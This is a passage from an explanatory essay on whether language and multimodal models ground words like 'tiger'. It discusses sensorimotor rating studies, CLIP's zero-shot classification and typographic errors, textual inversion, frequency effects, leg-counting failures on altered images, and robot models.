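| How much people experience it by sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
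| How much they experience it with the feet or legs | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Median for the non-sensorimotor features | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Median for the sensory and motor features | 0.35 | 0.57 |

In the 2025 version, Xu and colleagues also compared each model with individual people. In 16 of 28 comparisons on features unrelated to the senses or movement, they found no evidence that the model was less like a person than another person was. The same was true in only 4 of 24 comparisons on sensory features and 2 of 20 on movement features.

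The study's ratings show a gap in what models know about human experience, which is related to knowing what a tiger looks like but isn't the same thing. A model could correctly rate tigers high for sight and low for taste without knowing that they have stripes. It could also describe the stripes correctly and still get the ratings wrong, since people rarely need to write down how much they experience tigers by sight.

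Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on features that are closely related to sight in people's ratings. The correlation between improvement and closeness to sight was 0.77 across the 18 features. This suggests that learning from images may have caused the improvement, but GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and its developer had published little about them.

Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) found in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* that GPT-4o-mini's ratings for sight were almost uncorrelated with people's (a correlation of −0.08). GPT-4o-mini accepts images as well as text, so training on images evidently doesn't guarantee good ratings.

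Wu and colleagues then trained the model further on human ratings. They compared how the model and people arranged 1,572 English words according to all the sensory and motor ratings together. The correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58 for the English words, so the model had learned more than a list of English answers. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet training on them also raised the correlation for movement, from 0.11 to 0.35.

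But training the model on a question-and-answer task helped very little with the ratings. If the model had learned something general about how things look and feel, more of it would probably have carried over. Perhaps it mainly learned how people use a rating scale. In any case, the improvement came from thousands of judgements by people with senses, so it isn't evidence of what ordinary text can teach.

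The form of the question may matter more generally. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports that people and 21 models differed greatly and consistently in the properties they listed for abstract concepts. But it also reports features inside Google's Gemma models related to the senses, internal feelings and social life, so a model may represent more about such things than it lists. This may not apply to tigers, because people can see them, unlike abstract concepts such as justice.

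### Drawing a tiger that one has never seen

Someone who knows that tigers have stripes, legs and a tail still has to decide where to put them in a drawing. *A Vision Check-up for Language Models* (2024) tested language models by having them write computer code that draws shapes, objects and scenes. For a tiger, a model might write instructions for an orange ellipse, a smaller circle at one end, four rectangles below and a row of black lines across the ellipse. A separate program, called a renderer, then runs the code to produce the picture.

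The models could also improve a drawing without seeing it. The researchers gave a model its own code, asked it to improve the drawing, and repeated this several times. In another test, they gave models code and asked what it drew. A model that answers "tiger" has recognised something, but its input is text that lists shapes and their positions, whereas a camera supplies pixels that aren't labelled as parts of an ellipse.

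The drawings show that text can teach a rough layout of an animal's body, and not just sentences about it. But a drawing procedure isn't a recogniser. If we compared photographs with the drawing, a tiger lying down behind a bush would match badly, and an orange sofa with black stripes might match quite well.

The researchers also trained a vision network on pictures produced by the models' code, to test whether a text-only model could help train a vision system for real photographs. If a network learns useful features this way, text has taught more than how to draw, because the features work on pixels. But the network still needs something like ResNet-50's tiger row to identify tigers, and that usually comes from training on labelled photographs.

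A programmer could train a classifier without photographs by asking a model for a thousand different drawings of tigers and a thousand of lions, then running an ordinary training program on them. The drawings would already be labelled, because the programmer asked for each animal by name. The renderer and the training program would work equally well for teapots, so anything specific to tigers in the classifier would have come from text. I think this is the clearest way words alone could lead to a recogniser.

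A detector trained on pictures of tigers drawn as ellipses with lines on them would probably be bad. TrailGuard's tiger detector learned from computer renderings, so training pictures needn't be photographs. But its developers used three-dimensional models that were far more realistic than ellipses, and the people who make such models can look at tigers. A text-only language model would need to describe fur, muscles, shadows and undergrowth in enough detail for the renderer to reproduce them. Nothing rules this out in principle. People have written a great deal about how tigers look, but much less about how a tiger's shoulder looks from a camera tied to a tree at knee height.

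### A head start in learning to see

Engineers often build a multimodal model by connecting an image network to a language model already trained on text. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) examines how that earlier training affects what the combined model can do with pictures. The researchers ran more than 100 controlled experiments with language models of five sizes and varied the kinds of text the models were trained on.

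They found that text prepares a model for vision in two separable ways, one for perception and one for reasoning. The reasoning ability came mainly from code, mathematics and academic writing. It grew as models learned from more of this material, and it carried over to questions about pictures. This makes sense if answering a visual question involves some work that has little to do with vision. To tell which of three tigers is closest to the river, a system has to find the tigers and the river, but it also has to compare three distances, which a model can learn to do from text.

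The experiments don't show that the language models could see before researchers connected them to an image network. The researchers also had to train each combined system to relate the image network's output to words, and then to answer questions about pictures. Reading gave the models a head start in this training, much as a naturalist who has studied a field guide may need fewer sightings to learn a new bird. But if the image network turns a tiger and a leopard into the same vector, no amount of reading will help the language model tell which one is in the picture.

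## Systems trained on words and images together

A matching program has to infer which word goes with which pile of photographs, but a network can learn the pairing directly from captioned photographs on the web. The best-known network of this kind is CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) showed that CLIP could sort photographs into whatever categories a user typed, such as "tiger", "lion" and "zebra".

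### Typing a classifier

CLIP has two networks. The image encoder, which can be a version of ResNet-50, turns a picture into a vector. The text encoder, a transformer, turns text into a vector of the same length. Radford and colleagues trained both from scratch on 400 million pictures from the internet and their accompanying text. To cover a wide range of subjects, they searched for texts containing any of 500,000 words and phrases, including every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia.

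The researchers first tried training a network to predict the exact words of each caption. This was slow because captions vary widely. One person might caption a photograph of a tiger "Bengal tiger at rest" and another "our day at the zoo". They then switched to the easier task of matching captions to pictures, which made training four times as efficient in their comparison.

Each step of training goes like this:

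1. The program takes 32,768 pictures and their captions.
2. The encoders turn every picture and every caption into a vector, which the program scales to length 1.
3. The program calculates the cosine similarity of each picture with each caption, or about a billion values. The cosine is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
4. For each picture, a softmax turns these values into probabilities for all the captions. The program does the same for each caption and all the pictures.
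5. It adjusts the weights of both encoders to make the true pairs more probable.

After training, the vector of a tiger photograph should be more similar to the vector of "A photo of a tiger." than to that of "A photo of a lion." To build a classifier, a user types the names of some categories, and the text encoder turns each into a vector. For a picture with vector **v** and candidate texts with vectors **t**ₖ,

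P(tiger | picture) = exp(s × cos(**v**, **t**(tiger))) / Σₖ exp(s × cos(**v**, **t**ₖ))

Here *s* is a scaling factor that CLIP learns in training, up to a limit of 100. Suppose we show CLIP a photograph of a tiger and type three candidates. With *s* at 100 and some invented but realistic cosines, we get:

| Typed text | Cosine with the picture | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A photo of a tiger. | 0.28 | 95.0% |
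| A photo of a lion. | 0.25 | 4.7% |
| A photo of a zebra. | 0.22 | 0.2% |

Without the scaling factor, the probabilities would be 34%, 33% and 32%. If we delete "tiger" from the list, "lion" gets 95%, so CLIP's probabilities depend on the alternatives just as ResNet-50's do.

Because the vectors have length 1, their cosine is the same as their dot product, and we can write the score for "tiger" as

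score(tiger) = (s × **t**(tiger)) · **v**

This has the same form as the last step of an ordinary image classifier, without the constant, except that the text encoder produces the tiger row. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) describes the classifier as the image encoder followed by a table of weights built from the typed classes. A user of CLIP gets a tiger row by typing a word, whereas ResNet-50 got its row from training on about 1,300 labelled photographs of tigers.

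The five-character string "tiger" can yield a tiger recogniser, but only with trained text and image encoders. The base version of the text encoder has 63 million weights, or about 2 billion bits at 32 bits each, and the row of numbers it produces is useless without the image encoder. The string mainly selects something the encoders have already learned. If "G1073" had replaced "tiger" in every caption before training, typing "G1073" would have produced the recogniser, and "tiger" would have produced nothing useful. The people who wrote the captions supplied the link between the word and the pictures, and training stored it in the weights.

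The encoder also accepts phrases that may never have appeared in a caption, such as "a tiger asleep on a studio couch", so it is more than a list of stored rows. The surrounding words can also show which meaning of a word the user wants. ImageNet has one class for the bird and another for the machine, and the word "crane" alone doesn't distinguish them. Radford and colleagues found that putting each class name into "A photo of a …" raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points. Averaging the vectors from 80 such templates added another 3.5 points.

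The best CLIP model classified 76.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly, about the same as the original ResNet-50, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training photographs. Researchers call this "zero-shot" classification, by which Radford and colleagues meant that CLIP had not been trained on the collection used to test it. The term is slightly misleading, because CLIP had almost certainly learned from many captioned photographs of tigers.

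"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision", the paper that introduced CLIP, also compares naming a category with showing examples of it. On average, a classifier built from typed names did as well as one trained on four labelled pictures per category, using the same image encoder. The paper's explanation is that a picture contains many things, so a learner has to guess which one the label refers to. In Yudkowsky's example, someone points at a tiger and the listener can't tell whether they mean tigers or anything yellow. A name avoids this problem if the decoder has already learned it. But on flower species and satellite photographs, names were less useful than a single labelled picture, presumably because CLIP hadn't learned them well.

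### From pictures to a new word

Textual inversion, which Rinon Gal and colleagues introduced in 2022, starts with a few pictures and finds a vector that works as a word for what they show. The method uses a model that generates pictures from text by removing noise. In training, a program adds random noise to a photograph, and the model learns to predict that noise with the help of the caption.

Suppose a ranger has four photographs of one tigress and wants a word for her.

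1. She invents a placeholder, S\*, and gives it a starting vector, such as the one for "tiger".
2. The program adds noise to one of the photographs.
3. The model predicts the noise, using the caption "a photo of S\*".
4. The program adjusts the vector for S\*, but none of the model's weights, to reduce the error. It repeats this thousands of times with different noise.

The program is looking for the vector

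v\* = argmin over v of the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(x, "a photo of S\*", v)‖²

where ε is the noise, *x* the noisy photograph and ε_θ the model's prediction. The ranger can then type "an oil painting of S\* in the snow", and the model will draw something like her tigress.

The string S\* is arbitrary, and everything the program learned is in a vector of several hundred numbers. That is enough because the model can already draw tigers, snow and oil paintings. Because the ranger took all four photographs at the same waterhole, S\* could stand for the tigress, tigers in general, or tigers at that waterhole. The method tends to capture a thing's general look better than its exact shape, so it may well lose the stripe pattern that distinguishes this tigress from others.

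S\* helps a model draw the tigress, but not recognise her. For a model to recognise the tigress, the ranger could use a similar procedure with CLIP, adjusting the vector for S\* until the text encoder's output for "a photo of S\*" is close to the vectors for photographs of the tigress.

### Reading the label

Captions often repeat words that are visible in the picture, such as the name on a shop front, so CLIP also learned to read. In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues showed that a written word can override everything else in a picture. CLIP classified a green apple as "Granny Smith" with a probability of 85.6%. They then stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on the apple. A person who notices the label still sees an apple, but CLIP's probability for "iPod" rose to 99.7% and its probability for "Granny Smith" fell to 0.1%.

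CLIP's training explains this result fairly well. It rewards the network for finding the text that accompanies a picture, and "iPod" is a sensible guess for a picture with that word in the middle. The answer is wrong only if we want to know what kind of object is there. Similarly, a sign saying "TIGER" on an empty enclosure might make CLIP choose "tiger".

Goh and colleagues also found a unit in CLIP that fired for photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and drawings of Spider-Man. This makes the disjunction problem worse, because a unit that fires for tigers might also stand for the word "tiger".

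### Rare animals

CLIP is also much better at recognising things that appeared often in its training data. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) examined ten CLIP models and 24 models that generate pictures. For each of 4,029 concepts from standard tests, they counted the training pairs that had the concept in both the caption and the picture, and compared this count with how well the models did on that concept.

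Performance improved roughly in line with the logarithm of the count:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of training pairs)

Suppose a model recognises an animal 40% of the time after 1,000 pairs and 50% after 10,000. By this formula, it will need 100,000 pairs to reach 60% and a million to reach 70%. Tigers are popular, so a model trained on web pictures will have been trained on many pictures of them. The marbled cat, a small wild cat that lives in some of the same forests, is much less popular, and a model may need far more pictures of it than the web contains to recognise it as reliably as a tiger.

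Udandarao and colleagues tested whether models do better on frequent concepts only because the training data contain near-copies of the test pictures. They removed the 50 million training pairs most similar to the tests, out of 200 million, and the models still did better on frequent concepts. The same pattern appeared with entirely synthetic pictures and captions. However, the rare categories in standard tests are often bird species or aircraft models, which are hard to tell apart for other reasons, so frequency may not explain the whole difference.

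Later models still have trouble with exact names. The newsletter *Seedance creates new movie-making interface* describes a test called WorldVQA, in which "dog" counts as wrong if the question asks for the breed. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 47.4%. This result is only weak evidence that the problem persists, because the test doesn't record how often each thing appeared in training and developers have since released stronger models.

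### The five-legged puma

A multimodal model has learned from text that pumas have four legs, and it can also take a picture of one as input. Researchers can find out which source it relies on by making the two disagree. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add one leg to pictures of 91 animals, producing 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. They asked five leading models how many legs each animal had. They did the same with other familiar things, such as an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe added.

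The models answered every question about unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered animals, they were right 2.12% of the time, and about 94% of their wrong answers gave the normal number of legs. Accuracy on altered pictures across the whole test was 17.05%. Writing the subject's name at the top of the pictures lowered it by 4.49 points, while removing the backgrounds raised it to 38.14%, probably because the subjects became less familiar.

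Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues ran a larger test on 16 newer models in *CounterCount* (2026). They made 554 pairs of pictures, each showing an ordinary thing and a version of it with parts added or removed, such as a rabbit with four ears.

| Test | Who answered | Ordinary pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues, animals' legs | Five models, average | 100% | 2.12% |
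| Vo and colleagues, all subjects | Five models, average | 100% | 17.05% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | 16 models, average | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | People | 98.9% | 97.5% |

The two tests used different pictures, and the newer one offered four possible answers, so we can't conclude from the table that models have improved. Gemma-4-31B, a model that anyone can download, had the best score on altered pictures, at about 65%. The two commercial models, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, are not their developers' strongest, and Alzahrani and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning for the main test. Switching it on for four of the models raised their average score by only 3.8 points.

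The strongest models of late 2026 may do much better. AnotherWrapper (2026), a price-comparison site, lists a score of 83.6% for ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro on what appears to be the test by Vo and colleagues. The site gives no details of how the score was obtained, so this is only weak evidence.

Alzahrani and colleagues found that models failed to detect removed parts more often than added ones. When a part was missing, about two-thirds of the models' answers gave the normal number. If a model correctly classifies Kripke's three-legged tiger as a tiger but answers that it has four legs, it has taken the leg count from the standard description of tigers instead of from the image.

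Vo and colleagues found that a small model's internal vectors contained information about an animal's extra leg, but the model hardly used it in its answers. They trained a probe on these vectors to tell five-legged mammals from four-legged ones. The probe was right 95.26% of the time using only the output of the image encoder, and 89.08% of the time using the last layer of the language model. The complete model was right only 49.71% of the time, because it almost always answered "four".

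One could defend the model's answer as sensible. If the probe is right 95% of the time, it is about 20 times as likely to output "five legs" for a five-legged animal as for a four-legged one. But if only one photographed animal in 10,000 has five legs, the odds of a fifth leg after that output are still only about 20 to 10,000, or 1 to 500, so "four" is the better guess. People also rely on what they already know when they catch only a glimpse of an animal.

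The defence that a model is making a reasonable guess works less well once the model has a reason to expect odd animals. Alzahrani and colleagues warned the models that some pictures were digitally altered and told them to count only what they could see. Average accuracy on the altered pictures rose from 49.5% to 53.8%. People hardly needed the instruction, and scored 97.8% with it. If the models had only been making a reasonable guess, the warning should have changed their answers much more.

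Training can reduce the problem, at least for legs. In *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026), researchers trained small models to count the legs of simple computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals. One model's score on the altered animals from Vo and colleagues' test rose from 0% to 34.6%. The improvement on other altered things was smaller and less consistent, so the model had apparently learned to check legs but not to rely more on the image in general.

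### When a mistake has consequences

A robot that misjudges where an object is will drop it, whereas nothing happens to a chatbot that miscounts a tiger's legs. Vision-language-action models are networks that control robots by turning camera images and instructions into movements. In a post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière give Google's Gemini Robotics and the π series from the company Physical Intelligence as examples. Such models learn from recorded movements and readings of the robot's own position, as well as from pictures and text.

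Suppose someone tells a robot to put the toy tiger in the box. The network receives the instruction, the current camera picture and the positions of the robot's joints. It produces a short series of movements, the robot carries them out, and the camera supplies a new picture. This repeats until the toy is in the box or the robot has failed.

Much of the training for robot models is imitation. People operate robots by remote control, and the training program adjusts the network to make its movements more like theirs. This rewards the network for copying people. Because engineers mostly record successful attempts, it also indirectly rewards completing the task, such as putting a toy in a box. Some models also learn from their own attempts. Physical Intelligence's π\*0.6, from 2025, learned from its successes and failures and from people who stepped in to correct it.

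A robot can learn from attempts to grasp things to distinguish a toy tiger from a good photograph of one, a distinction that an image classifier's training doesn't reward. If the robot reaches for the toy in the photograph, its fingers close on paper and the attempt fails. Training on such attempts favours internal states that respond to a solid toy and not to a picture of one. The robot may still initially respond to the photograph as if it were a toy, but the failed grasp gives us a reason to call that response an error.

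Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly say that training keeps at least some of these states because they help the robot achieve a certain result. They are right about toys, cups and shirts, which robots can pick up. But robots of this kind don't learn by handling live tigers, so whatever they have learned about tigers comes from captions, text and pictures.

### Is this grounding?

CLIP is a good start by Harnad's standard, because it attaches names to learned recognisers. But he also requires a system to learn from what it does, and CLIP doesn't act. A robot that learns from its own failures meets this requirement for a small set of household objects, but it falls far short of doing everything a person can do.

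A robot that had never seen a tiger might still be able to ground "tiger" indirectly, through a description. If it had handled striped shirts, toy cats and boxes of different sizes, it might have grounded "stripes", "cat" and "large", though a toy cat is a questionable basis for learning about cats. People who have never seen a tiger do much better, because they have directly grounded many more words.

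On the theory that a state stands for what training selected it to carry information about, CLIP's vector for "tiger" has some content, because training kept it for matching pictures whose captions mentioned tigers. But the apple with the label suggests that this content is closer to "picture that goes with the word 'tiger'" than to "tiger". Training a chatbot to answer questions about pictures accurately gives a better reason to say that its states concern what the picture shows. Even then, training must have kept a state because the information it carried was useful. The small model's image encoder carried information about the fifth leg, but if the rest of the model never used that information, training can hardly have kept it for helping to count legs. By this standard, the case is strongest for the robots' states, at least those concerning things the robots can pick up.

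Training on pictures matters least if a word's reference depends on how a community uses it. The people who wrote CLIP's captions used "tiger" for tigers, and if a text-only model can inherit reference from such people, so can CLIP. CLIP would then be wrong when it classified Kripke's striped reptiles as tigers, even though nothing in the pictures could show this.

Deference usually involves accepting correction from experts as well as inheriting a word from them. Putnam would have accepted a botanist's correction about his elms. CLIP's classifier can't accept a zoologist's correction about the reptiles, because it would treat "these are not tigers" as just another text to compare with the picture. A chatbot that accepts both words and pictures can use the correction for the rest of the conversation. But the models that kept reporting the normal number of legs, after a warning that the pictures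 might be altered, suggest that it won't always do so.

Nobody used S\* before the ranger did, so she cannot defer to other speakers about what it refers to. Its vector comes from four photographs that fit several descriptions. If S\* refers to one particular tigress, and not to tigers at that waterhole, this is probably because the ranger meant it to.
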